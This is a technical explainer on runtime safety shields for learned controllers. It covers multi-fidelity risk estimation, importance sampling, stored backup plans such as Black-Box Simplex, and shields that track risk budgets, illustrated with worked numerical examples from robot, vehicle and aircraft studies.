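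The fast simulator therefore doesn't have to be accurate, but its results must rise and fall with those of the slow one. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely they do so. Wang, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control*, derive the best weight,

*a* = *ρ* · *σ*<sub>slow</sub> / *σ*<sub>fast</sub>,

where each *σ* is the standard deviation of one simulator's output. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

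*V* · [(1 − *ρ*²)/*n* + *ρ*²/*N*],

where *V* is the variance of a single slow run.

Five slow runs take 25 milliseconds and give an estimate with a variance of *V*/5, or 0.20 *V*. Four slow runs and 100 fast ones take the same time. With a correlation of 0.9, their combined estimate has a variance of 0.19*V*/4 + 0.81*V*/100, or about 0.056 *V*. The slow simulator alone would need 18 runs, or 90 milliseconds, to match that.

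The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Variance with 4 slow and 100 fast runs | Variance with 5 slow runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.015 *V* | 0.20 *V* |
| 0.9 | 0.056 *V* | 0.20 *V* |
| 0.7 | 0.13 *V* | 0.20 *V* |
| 0.5 | 0.19 *V* | 0.20 *V* |
| 0.3 | 0.23 *V* | 0.20 *V* |

Below a correlation of about 0.46, the vehicle would do better to spend the time on a fifth slow run.

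Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give a formula for the gain from the best possible division of time. For one slow and one fast simulator, the variance, as a share of what slow runs alone would give in the same time, is

(√(1 − *ρ*²) + √(*ρ*²*c*))²,

where *c* is the cost of a fast run divided by the cost of a slow one. With a correlation of 0.9 and a cost ratio of 1 to 100, this is 0.28, or 0.055 *V* in the example. Four slow runs and 100 fast ones are therefore almost the best choice.

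Even with unlimited fast runs, the variance would still be 0.19*V*/4, or 0.048 *V*, because the two simulators don't agree perfectly and there are only four slow runs to measure the difference. The estimator can also include several fast simulators, and *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the general form. But *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) proves that the usual scheme can't reduce the variance any further than a single fast simulator would if its exact average were known, and presents a different scheme without this limit.

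### Using several time steps

*Multilevel* methods use the same idea, but the simulators differ only in how finely they divide time or space. In the simple simulator from the earlier stopping-distance example, a vehicle moving at 1.95 metres per second stops in about 1.852 metres with steps of 50 milliseconds, 1.877 with steps of 25, and 1.889 with steps of 12.5. The differences are about 2.4 and 1.2 centimetres, so the second is about half the first.

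If *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>L</sub> are the results with ever shorter steps, the average for the shortest step is

E[*P*<sub>L</sub>] = E[*P*<sub>1</sub>] + E[*P*<sub>2</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>] + … + E[*P*<sub>L</sub> − *P*<sub>L−1</sub>].

The program estimates the first term from many quick runs with long steps. The later terms are small and usually vary little from run to run, so it can estimate them from a few slower pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair must use the same random disturbances, or their difference would contain the random variation of both. Wang and colleagues show that their estimator has a higher variance than ordinary Monte Carlo if the paired runs don't share samples.

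Multilevel methods give every difference a weight of one, whereas multi-fidelity methods choose the weights and let the fast simulator leave out anything, including whole parts of the machine. Wang and colleagues combine the two, so each move to a slower simulator can shorten the time step, add state variables, or both.

They report that their estimator needs computation proportional to 1/*ε*² to reach an error of *ε*, while ordinary Monte Carlo needs 1/*ε*³, so reducing the error to a tenth would take 100 times as much computation instead of 1,000. The comparison is unfair because the higher figure applies when the program has to shorten the time step as well as add runs, whereas their estimator treats its slowest simulator as the truth. For a fixed simulator, ordinary Monte Carlo also needs 100 times as much computation, so combining simulators saves a constant factor.

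### What Wang and colleagues tested

The safety test has five variables that all start at 1 and drift towards zero while random noise pushes them up and down. A run is safe if no variable falls below zero within one unit of time. The complete simulation follows all five variables, and four simpler simulations follow only the first one, two, three or four variables. The three simplest use time steps of 0.1, and the other two use 0.05.

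Wang and colleagues assigned the five levels 1, 10, 20, 50 and 500 units of computation per run. They compared their method with ordinary Monte Carlo, with multilevel and multi-fidelity methods used separately, and with subset simulation, which multiplies the probabilities of reaching one dangerous state after another. They treated the result of 100 million runs of the complete simulation as the true answer. Their combined method had the smallest error for a given amount of computation. Varying only the time step or using only simpler models also beat ordinary Monte Carlo and subset simulation. They show the errors in a graph but don't list the values.

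The test does not show that the method would work in a shield. Wang and colleagues assumed the costs instead of measuring them, and they did not run the program against a deadline. They also set all the weights to 1 instead of using the best weights they had derived, which might reduce the error further.

Failures were also common in this test, since the equations imply that only about 20 to 30 per cent of runs stay safe. Even a handful of complete runs would include several failures, so the test can't show that the method handles rare events better, although Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence that it does.

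A second test used the same kind of estimator to choose commands for a simple machine with one state variable. The three models were assumed to need 1, 20 and 40 units of computation. Combining them controlled the machine about as well as the accurate model alone and used less computation. This test had no deadline either, and no published work seems to have tested such an estimator against a vehicle's control deadline.

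### Failures too rare to appear

A shield usually has to distinguish a very small risk from a slightly larger one. Suppose it may accept an action only if the crash probability is below 0.1 per cent. If the probability were exactly 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no crash in *N* runs would be 0.999<sup>N</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 runs. The shield therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below this limit, which would take 15 seconds with the slow simulator. Four slow runs without a crash only show, with the same confidence, that the probability is below 53 per cent.

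The fast simulator can't fill this gap, because a correlation of 0.9 between clearances doesn't mean that the same runs crash in both simulators. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that, for a failure probability, the correlation that matters is between the outcomes (crash or no crash). Suppose the clearances in both simulators are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If 1 per cent of runs crash in each, the outcomes have a correlation of only about 0.54. If 0.1 per cent crash, the correlation is about 0.44, and four slow runs with 100 fast ones then give a slightly worse estimate than five slow runs.

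Suppose the true crash probability is 0.1 per cent in both simulators and the program uses the best weight, 0.44. These are the most common results:

- In about 90 per cent of decisions, no run crashes in either simulator, and the estimate is exactly zero.
- In about 9 per cent, one of the runs done only in the fast simulator crashes, and the estimate is 0.44 per cent.
- In about 0.4 per cent, a slow run crashes, and the estimate is at least 14 per cent.
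- In about 0.2 per cent, the fast simulator crashes on a shared input but the slow one doesn't, and the estimate is about −11 per cent.

The estimator is unbiased because its average over many decisions is 0.1 per cent. But none of the individual estimates is close to 0.1 per cent, and one is a negative probability. A shield that accepted every action with an estimate of zero would accept most actions with a true risk of 0.1 per cent, relying on only four slow runs.

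The method works better for large risks. If an action had a 30 per cent chance of a crash and the verdicts had a correlation of 0.9, the estimate's standard deviation would be 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for five slow runs. The method might therefore detect a very risky action, but it couldn't establish that an ordinary one is safe.

Four shared runs are also too few to measure the correlation reliably. If all four are safe in both simulators, the program can't calculate a correlation between the verdicts. Even for clearances, a measured correlation of 0.9 from four pairs of normally distributed values has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.998. Janson and colleagues add that estimating the weight from the same runs introduces a bias. This bias becomes negligible with many runs, but may not be negligible with four.

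Wang and colleagues assume that the correlations are known. Engineers could measure them beforehand, but Chaudhuri and Willcox note that correlations can vary from one design to another, and they may also vary between situations. Two simulators might agree closely on a dry floor but poorly on a wet one. If the outputs have equal variance and the program uses a weight of 0.9 when the true correlation is 0.3, the estimate's variance rises to 0.31 *V*, whereas five slow runs would have given 0.20 *V*.

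### Making failures more common in the runs

Most ordinary runs are safe and reveal little about how the machine might crash. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives those runs less weight to compensate. Each run's weight is π/*q*, where π is the input's true probability and *q* is the probability with which the program draws it.

Suppose the vehicle crashes when, and only when, it meets an oil patch, which happens once in 1,000 times. The program could put an oil patch in half of its runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. On average, two of four slow runs would crash, giving an estimate of 2 × 0.002/4, or 0.1 per cent. The estimate would be from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent in seven out of eight decisions. With oil patches at their normal frequency, four runs would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

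This works only if the designer knows which causes of a crash to look for. If the vehicle also had a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing because of a wheel fault, and the program simulated wheel faults no more often than before, four runs would almost never include one. The estimate would still be unbiased, but in nearly every decision it would leave out half the risk.

A fast simulator can help find the dangerous conditions. In Chaudhuri and Willcox's version, the program runs the fast simulator on many inputs, fits a probability distribution to those that fail, and draws the slow simulator's inputs from that distribution. Only failures in the slow simulator count toward the estimate. If the fast simulator is wrong, the estimate varies more but stays unbiased, as long as the fitted distribution gives some chance to every input that could occur.

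Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, tested importance sampling on a simulated aircraft following a 13-second path past obstacles. The collision probability was about 0.4 per cent. Their program first looks for the most likely collisions, such as a wing hitting a particular obstacle, and works out which disturbances would cause each one. It draws disturbances from a mixture of nine such cases and the ordinary distribution, which covers collisions the search may have missed. As the runs proceed, it adjusts how often it uses each case.

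With 1,000 runs, the method had a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for ordinary Monte Carlo, which would need about 24 times as many runs to match it. In one example, a version that didn't adjust the mixture assigned too low a probability to a collision that occurred in two runs, and each of those runs had a very large weight.

The adjusting version gave a usable estimate within 500 runs, or about two seconds on one processor thread. This is shorter than the 13-second path but 80 times the example vehicle's time budget. Finding the likely collisions alone took 0.28 seconds.

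Janson and colleagues combined importance sampling with a correction from a simpler model. The simpler model replaces each nearby obstacle with a flat surface, and its average number of crossings can be calculated directly, without extra runs. Its results usually correlated with the simulated collisions at about 0.8. At that correlation, the correction alone would reduce the variance to about 36 per cent of its original value.

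The program used the estimates to plan paths with a collision probability of about 1 per cent. Each plan took roughly 1,700 to 3,000 simulated runs in total, spread over several candidate paths. Ordinary Monte Carlo would need about 38,000 runs to measure one path's risk to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Planning and risk estimation together took 5 to 10 seconds, not counting work the program could do beforehand.

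### Running simulations in parallel

Simulated runs don't depend on each other, so a computer with many processors can do them at the same time. For the example vehicle, 3,000 fast runs would take 150 milliseconds on one processor and 25 milliseconds on six, if dividing up the work took no time. The same number of slow runs would need 600 processors to finish that quickly.

Karjol and Alawneh ran simulations on graphics processors, which can do thousands of similar calculations at once. They allowed 700 milliseconds for the car's whole response, roughly a human driver's reaction time, and subtracted 120 for perception and 50 for the decision. In the remaining 530 milliseconds, a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for vehicles, completed about 25,000 runs, and a cheaper model completed about 8,000.

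If the crash probability is 0.1 per cent, about 25 of 25,000 runs will end in a crash, which is enough to estimate the probability to within about 20 per cent. However, the same computer would complete at most about 1,200 runs in 25 milliseconds. The real number would be lower, because with fewer than about 10,000 runs, starting the calculation and moving the data take up much of the time.

Computing time also affects safety. At 30 metres per second, the car travels almost 16 metres in 530 milliseconds. This is more than the 10.5-metre difference between the starting distances that give a 5 per cent and a 1 per cent crash probability. The published starting distances don't include this travel because each simulation begins when the brakes receive the command.

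To run so many simulations, Karjol and Alawneh used a simple model in which the other vehicle stands still and the car can't steer. The model also leaves out perception errors, the cycling of the anti-lock brakes, and the loss of braking as the brakes heat up. They say a more detailed model would fit into the same program but make each run take longer.

A program can sometimes calculate the risk without random runs. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) describes such a calculation for a racing car overtaking another. For each moment, the program takes a probability distribution for the other car's position, evaluates it at a fixed set of points inside the space its own car would occupy, and adds up the results to get the probability of an overlap. It then combines these probabilities into a risk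 for the whole manoeuvre.

The program produces an estimate in about a millisecond, which would easily fit in the time the vehicle has available. In 446 overtaking situations from a racing simulator, it reduced the error by an average of 77 per cent compared with five other methods. It finds rare collisions as easily as common ones, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the predicted distribution. It also uses approximations, such as treating the positions of the other car's corners and centre as independent.

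### Estimates prepared beforehand

Engineers can also estimate the risk in advance and store the result for the shield to look up. For example, a braking system could store the 111.1-metre limit from Karjol and Alawneh's simulations and compare it with the measured distance. This comparison takes almost no time. A complete system would store limits for many speeds and road conditions.

Karjol and Alawneh calculated their limits from 12,000 runs, after checking that the average and spread of the stopping distances had stabilised. The limit for a 0.1 per cent crash probability, 122.7 metres, is therefore based on only about 12 crashes, and more runs could change it noticeably. Without a deadline, engineers have time for those runs.

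The slow simulator also becomes practical, because at 5 milliseconds per run, 3,000 runs for each of 10,000 situations would take about 42 hours on one processor. Multi-fidelity methods can shorten this, and Chaudhuri and Willcox report reductions of orders of magnitude in some engineering problems. But if the simulators' verdicts have a correlation of only 0.44, their formula gives a reduction in computing time of about 11 per cent for the example. Importance sampling would probably help more.

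Chaudhuri and Willcox also describe ways to reuse work when evaluating a series of designs. Engineers can use earlier results to correct the estimate for a similar design, and they can draw inputs for the next design from the distribution used to find failures in the previous one. A shield might reuse work between control periods in the same way, since a vehicle's situation often changes little in 50 milliseconds. It would still need new simulation runs, and the old distribution could become useless if a pedestrian stepped into the road.

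### Unbiased with respect to the simulator

For all of these estimators, "unbiased" means the average estimate equals the slow simulator's answer. *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* distinguishes bias relative to the slow simulator from error relative to an unknown "truth" model, an error its method is not meant to reduce.

Extra runs therefore can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both simulators, such as the unmapped glass door. If such hazards cause a crash in one in 1,000 situations, the real risk is at least 0.1 per cent even when the simulated risk is zero.

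## Guarantees when time runs out

A shield may not finish checking an action by the deadline, whatever method it uses. The machine can still stay safe if the shield always holds a complete plan that an earlier check has shown to be safe, and the machine continues with that plan whenever the new check fails or runs late.

The stored plan matters because a vehicle keeps moving after the shield rejects an action. The vehicle still needs an action for the next control period, and an unchecked one may be as dangerous as the one rejected.

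### Storing a full backup sequence

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, turn this idea into a complete design. In an ordinary Simplex system, engineers must prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. In Black-Box Simplex they don't have to, so the backup can be a neural network or an optimiser that sometimes fails. The shield instead checks the plan that the backup produces each time:

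1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup planner adds more commands, making a sequence that starts with the proposal and should end somewhere safe.
3. The shield checks the whole sequence. If the sequence passes in time, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the shield keeps the stored one.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the shield deletes that command. If only one command is left, the shield keeps it and the machine repeats it.

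In the earlier example, the vehicle is 2 metres from a wall and moving at 1.9 metres per second when its controller proposes to accelerate for 50 milliseconds. The backup planner adds 39 periods of full braking, then a command to stand still. This sequence passes the safety check, so the shield stores it and the vehicle accelerates to 1.95 metres per second. If the next check is late, the vehicle carries out the first braking command and slows to 1.9 metres per second. If the check after that passes, the learned controller resumes control. If every later check is late, the vehicle carries out the remaining stored commands and stops 2.5 millimetres from the wall.

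Model predictive shielding and Black-Box Simplex both fall back on a recovery they have already simulated. Model predictive shielding stores a policy, which must compute a new command in every period, while Black-Box Simplex stores the commands themselves, so they are available even if the backup planner crashes.

### The proof and what it assumes

Mehmood and colleagues call a sequence *permanently safe* from a given state if the machine breaks no rule while it executes the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. The claim, proved by induction, is that at every step *i* the stored sequence *s*<sub>i</sub> is permanently safe from the machine's state *x*<sub>i</sub>.

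- At the start, the claim holds because engineers supply a permanently safe sequence *s*₀.
- At each step, the shield either keeps *s*<sub>i</sub> or replaces it with a sequence that has passed the check. Either way, it holds a permanently safe sequence. After the machine executes the first command, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state, because the check covered everything that could follow.

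The machine therefore never breaks a rule, whatever the learned controller and the backup planner propose. Deadlines don't appear in the proof because a late check has the same effect as a failed one.

The guarantee requires a safe start. In the experiments, the simulated aircraft began with a stored plan to circle forever, and the robots began at rest.

The model must also be right, including the limits it assumes on disturbances. This is demanding for a stored sequence, because commands fixed in advance can't correct for a gust of wind or a slippery patch. Prediction errors also build up over time, so a long plan may fail the check for that reason alone.

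Every sequence must end somewhere safe, and this condition is easy to get slightly wrong. In one experiment, robots must stay at least 1.7 units apart. The shield accepts a sequence if the robots keep this distance throughout and their straight paths from the final positions never cross. But two robots approaching each other on parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass this test, then come closer than 1.7 units. The backup sends the robots outwards from the centre of a circle, so this case may never have come up.

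Finally, the switch has to work on time. The proof assumes that the proposal, the check and the action happen at the same instant, but during a 25-millisecond check the example vehicle travels almost 5 centimetres, about twenty times the distance it had to spare. The shield must therefore check the sequence from the state the vehicle will be in when the command takes effect.

A shield that rejected every new sequence would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem about when the learned controller keeps control. It keeps control at every step if each of its commands can be followed by a backup sequence that keeps the system permanently safe, the backup planner finds such a sequence whenever one exists, and the shield accepts every permanently safe sequence. Real planners and checks only approximate the last two conditions.

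### Robots and aircraft

In the first experiment, simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. With 12 robots, the shield rejected the proposed sequence ten times and used the stored one instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. With seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and one that allowed for disturbances at every step took about 2 milliseconds. Both would fit within the example vehicle's time budget, although either check could take longer than the time reported.

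The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The learned backup was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues applied it to larger groups by having each aircraft respond to the closest threat.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
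|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The shield required 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent them on much wider detours. The shield let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes because it intervened only when it had to.

These results don't show that the check would be fast enough in flight. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, a single processor could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in each two-second control period. Every pair of aircraft must be moving apart for several of those seconds to pass the check, which leaves little time for the avoiding manoeuvre. On that hardware, the shield might often have had to use its stored plan.

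### A stored plan behind a neural network

Model predictive control plans a sequence of commands by solving an optimisation problem in every control period. A neural network can propose a similar sequence much faster, but the sequence may break a limit. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stored plan to make such a network safe.

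The program simulates the network's proposed sequence. It accepts the sequence if every state and command stays within its limits, the last state lies in a terminal set, and the sequence isn't much worse for the task than the stored plan. Otherwise, it uses the stored plan.

After each step, the program drops the command it has just used and appends one from a simple controller that keeps the machine inside the terminal set. The new plan is valid because it passes through the remaining states of the old plan, then through one more state in the terminal set. The plan therefore never gets shorter, whereas the vehicle in the braking example uses up its stored commands until it stops.

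Clement and colleagues tested this in simulation on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm. Without the filter, the learned policies broke a limit in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of runs. With it, they broke none in 3,000 runs for each of three policies on each system. The program used the network's proposal in 97.2 to 99.1 per cent of steps.

Reusing the stored plan took 0.08 to 0.13 milliseconds on average, and generating and checking a new one took 0.32 to 0.46. The conventional optimiser averaged 12 to 35 milliseconds. These times were measured on one core of a server processor, so a small onboard processor would probably take longer.

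The simulated machines behaved exactly as the program's model predicted, and every run started from a state where the optimiser had found a valid plan. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, Clement and colleagues checked the terminal set at many sample points but not everywhere, so the guarantee for those two depends on an unproved assumption. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the measured state.

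A safe stored plan can still do the task badly. When Clement and colleagues started the machines with deliberately poor plans and followed them to the end, the controller's own measure of error and effort was 11 to 71 per cent higher than under the optimiser's control. With new proposals from the network, it was 0.1 to 5.3 per cent higher. A shield whose checks are often late would lose much of this improvement.

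### Starting the check early

A shield can sometimes avoid running out of time by starting its analysis before it knows which action the controller will choose. A robot driving along a corridor, for example, doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) use the time before then to analyse all the choices the robot will have.

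The other robots keep moving, so the program has to account for everywhere they might be when the robot arrives. It uses a model of how likely they are to take each route. For each choice, it calculates the lowest collision probability the robot could achieve over a fixed number of further steps. It then blocks choices that are much riskier than the safest one.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake and timed 200 analyses for each look-ahead distance. With a look-ahead of up to 17 steps, every analysis took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. The time grows exponentially with the distance. With nearly 30 steps, the average was over 10 seconds and the slowest analyses took minutes. A look-ahead of 15 steps was enough to keep the learned player from losing any games to collisions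 during training. It later won about 96 per cent of its games, compared with 54 per cent without the shield.

If an opponent chooses a route while the snake is still in the corridor, the program can repeat the analysis with that information. If the new analysis doesn't finish in time, the shield still has the first result, although it may be out of date. For example, two exits that looked equally risky may no longer be so once the opponent has headed for one of them.

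Könighofer and colleagues give no rule for what to do when the first analysis finishes late. A robot, unlike a snake, might be able to stop and wait. Its shield could let it enter a corridor only after checking that it can stop safely before the end, which would give it a stored plan. Waiting without such a check could be dangerous, because another robot might be coming the other way.

The shield could also analyse 10 steps first, then 15, then 20, and use the last completed result. But if it has only completed the 15-step analysis, it can't detect a collision 18 steps away. A short look-ahead is therefore not conservative, unlike a reachable set computed with coarse time steps.

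Starting early also means checking every available action, as a preemptive shield does. Online shielding therefore suits a robot that decides every few seconds better than a vehicle that decides 20 times a second.

### Mean and worst-case times

An optimiser's worst-case solution time can be far above its mean. On the robot arm, Clement and colleagues' optimiser averaged 35.3 milliseconds per solution, with a standard deviation of 270.2 milliseconds. These figures imply that at least one solution took 2.1 seconds or more, about 60 times the average.

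A machine in regular use will also soon take longer over a decision than it ever did in a short test. If a program has run 200 times and the next run is like the others, there is a 1 in 201 chance that it will be the slowest yet. At that rate, a machine that makes 72,000 decisions an hour would make about 360 an hour that are slower than any in the test.

With a stored plan, the designer needs a proven upper limit on running time only for the parts that must always work: the timer, the step that reads the next stored command, and the step that sends it to the motors. These parts do the same small amount of work every time, so their running time is much easier to bound than an optimiser's. The check can finish late without making the machine unsafe.

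Late checks still affect how well the machine does its job, because a late check on a safe action has the same effect as a false alarm.

### Unusual and hostile inputs

Late checks tend to occur in clusters. In a cascade where a fast check sends flagged actions to a slower one, a crowded street can cause the fast check to flag many actions at once, which can delay the slower checks. Someone could also cause this on purpose, for example by holding objects close to a vehicle's path.

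Suppose five of the example vehicles share one processor, and each needs a verdict within the same 25 milliseconds. With the error rates used earlier, checking a proposal takes 3.17 milliseconds on average, so checking all five takes about 16. Although this average is within the deadline, the processor can't always finish in time, because the five cheap checks leave only 20 milliseconds, enough for one costly check. If the flags are independent, two or more vehicles will need a costly check in about 9 per cent of periods, even in ordinary traffic. If the cheap check flags all five proposals, the processor would need 105 milliseconds.

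An overloaded shield must not accept unchecked actions, or an attacker could overload it to get a dangerous action through. Mehmood and colleagues suggest capping the time each component may take. If a controller gets stuck in an endless loop, the shield assumes a default sequence. If the check takes too long, the machine continues its stored plan. In the example, four of the five vehicles would do this. The attacker can then slow or stop the vehicles but can't make the shield accept an unchecked action.

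Reserving computing capacity for each vehicle can keep one vehicle's difficulties from affecting the others. If each of the five vehicles had its own processor, all could always finish both checks, but each processor would be busy for only about 13 per cent of the time budget on average. It would be cheaper for the vehicles to share one processor and take turns running the costly check. Each vehicle would then be guaranteed one costly check every 250 milliseconds, however many of the other vehicles' actions needed checking. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, so that they can't crash the operating system that the shield depends on.

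None of this prevents an attacker from keeping a vehicle at a standstill, which may be dangerous on a motorway. The stored plan should therefore end somewhere the vehicle can safely stay, such as the side of the road. Neither Mehmood and colleagues nor Clement and colleagues tested their designs against deliberate overload.

### How small risks add up

Many checks can only show that an action is probably safe. Suppose each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one accident in an hour of 72,000 decisions is

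1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>72,000</sup> ≈ 7 per cent.

After ten hours the risk is about 51 per cent if the chances are independent. Even if they aren't, the risk for an hour can't exceed 7.2 per cent, the sum of the risks of the separate decisions. To keep the hourly risk below one in a million using that sum, the designer would need to limit the risk per decision to about one in 72 billion, which no practical number of tests could confirm.

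Some shields don't limit the total risk over a run. The online shield for Snake compares each action with the safest one available, so it allows the safest action even if that action carries a 30 per cent risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how shields of this type can let the risk for the whole run exceed a set limit.

In a version of their example, a journey has three stages. In each of the first two, the machine can take a safe road or a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk of a crash. The third stage has an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Taking one shortcut makes the total risk 19 per cent, and taking both makes it 27.1 per cent.

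Suppose the risk limit for the journey is 20 per cent, and the shield allows any action that at most doubles the lowest risk achievable from that point. At the first stage, the shortcut raises the remaining risk from 10 to 19 per cent, so the shield allows it. The figures are the same at the second stage, so the shield allows the shortcut again. The machine then exceeds the limit, even though each step followed the shield's rule. To enforce the limit, the shield has to record whether the machine has already taken a shortcut.

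### Why no shield can allow every safe controller

Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there are situations in which every shield that enforces the limit, even one with memory, interferes with at least one safe controller.

In one example, a road leads left or right with equal probability. On each side, the controller can choose a careful action or a reckless one that is certain to cause a crash. The probability of a crash must be at most 50 per cent. A controller that is reckless only on the left meets this limit, as does one that is reckless only on the right, but one that is reckless on both sides always crashes.

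Suppose the machine goes left and the controller proposes the reckless action. The shield cannot observe what the controller would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a controller that may have been within the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the right in other runs, and so interferes with a different safe controller.

Heck and colleagues therefore have the shield choose in advance which risks to allow. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the choices in a log of earlier runs. It adds each choice to the allowed list if the riskiest behaviour that the longer list permits is still within the limit. In the example, it might add recklessness on the left and then refuse to add it on the right. The result depends on the order of the log.

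A shield can also add choices from its own runs to its list, but only between runs. If it updated the list during a run, it could approve reckless actions on whichever side the machine went to. Each approval would look acceptable by itself, but the machine would crash every time.

The table gives results for a simulated delivery drone with a controller that ignores safety.

| Shield | Risk limit | Measured risk | Share of actions allowed |
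|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safest actions | None needed | 0% | 21% |
| Built from a log | 1% | 1.0% | 22% |
| Built from a log | 5% | 5.0% | 26% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 20.0% | 66% |
| Step-by-step rule | 20% | 24.0% | 100% |

A strict limit on the whole run therefore blocked most of this controller's actions, and accepting a 5 per cent risk allowed very few more. The step-by-step rule allowed every action and broke the limit. Results varied widely between controllers. A 5 per cent limit raised the share of allowed actions from 55 to 86 per cent for a more cautious controller, but did not raise it for one that acted at random.

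The shield that updates between runs answered 700 to 1,800 queries per second, or one every 0.6 to 1.4 milliseconds on average, including simulation time. This would meet the example vehicle's time limit, but the work per query grows with the length of the run, and an hour of driving contains 72,000 decisions. Heck and colleagues also assume that the shield has the true probability of every outcome.

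### Carrying a risk budget from step to step

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield a *violation budget*, the probability of breaking the rules that is still allowed for the rest of the run. Before each action, the controller divides this budget among the states that might follow. If *y* is the current budget, *P*(*s*′) the probability of reaching state *s*′, and *v*(*s*′) the budget assigned to that state, the shield requires

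the sum of *P*(*s*′) · *v*(*s*′) over all possible next states ≤ *y*.

A crash uses a budget of 1, and every other state must get a budget of at least the lowest risk known to be achievable from that state. The expected budget therefore never grows, so the probability of a crash can't exceed the starting budget.

On the three-stage journey, the machine starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut and survives, its remaining budget *v* must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *v* ≤ 0.2, so *v* is at most 0.111. The shield then blocks a second shortcut, which would need at least 0.19. If the machine takes the safe road first, it still has 0.2 and may take the second shortcut.

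The budget also deals with the fork in the road. Before it is settled which way the machine will go, the controller has to assign a budget to each side, such as 1 to the left and 0 to the right. This gives the shield a measure of the controller's risk on the side that the machine never visits. With a suitable division, the shield can allow any safe controller. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof, because their shield doesn't receive that information. But an ordinary controller doesn't output a division, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose it by a rule of thumb in their experiments.

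They also drop the assumption that the probabilities are known. Their program uses samples to estimate a range for each probability, and the shield assumes the worst values within these ranges. They compared this with a shield that treated the best estimates as exact. With small and moderate numbers of samples, that shield often failed to meet the safety requirement, while the cautious one met it in every test they could run. In a version of Pac-Man, small samples gave such wide ranges that the program couldn't build a shield. With somewhat more data, it could build one, but the controller earned lower rewards.

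The guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence, and showing that a risk is very small takes far more data than these experiments used. The largest sample was 20,000 trials of each action in each state. If a crash is possible but none occurs in 20,000 trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent range for its probability is still about 180 in a million. The actual ranges have to be wider, because the 95 per cent confidence must apply to all of them together.

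### Spending the budget on what the shield learns

Sometimes a shield lacks exact values for only a few fixed quantities, such as how well the brakes work. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with cautious limits on these quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive. Engineers prove in advance that the machine is safe whenever the limits are correct. Because the measurements contain random errors, each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts that chance from a *safety budget*, the total chance of error allowed for the whole run, which is typically about one in a million.

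Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation during the run is at most the initial budget. This holds for any number of decisions, because a limit on a fixed quantity that is correct for the first decision is correct for the rest. If the example vehicle allots a risk of one in a million to a single estimate of its braking, the total risk over 72,000 decisions is still at most one in a million. The guarantee holds only while the vehicle's braking stays the same, so the estimate could become unsafe if the vehicle drove onto a damp floor.

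Suppose each braking measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, and the vehicle averages 100 of them. If it uses the whole budget on this estimate, it must plan for braking 0.048 weaker than the measured average. If it uses only a hundredth of the budget, that margin grows to 0.056. Saving 99% of the budget for later estimates therefore adds only 0.008 to the margin, although each later estimate needs new measurements.

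The shield must choose the measurements' weights without using their values. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements favorable to the brakes, and the stated chance of error would be wrong. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control period.

Once the remaining budget is too small for another estimate, the shield keeps its current limits. The machine stays as safe as before, but the shield can no longer relax those limits, even if later measurements would show that the machine's brakes are excellent.

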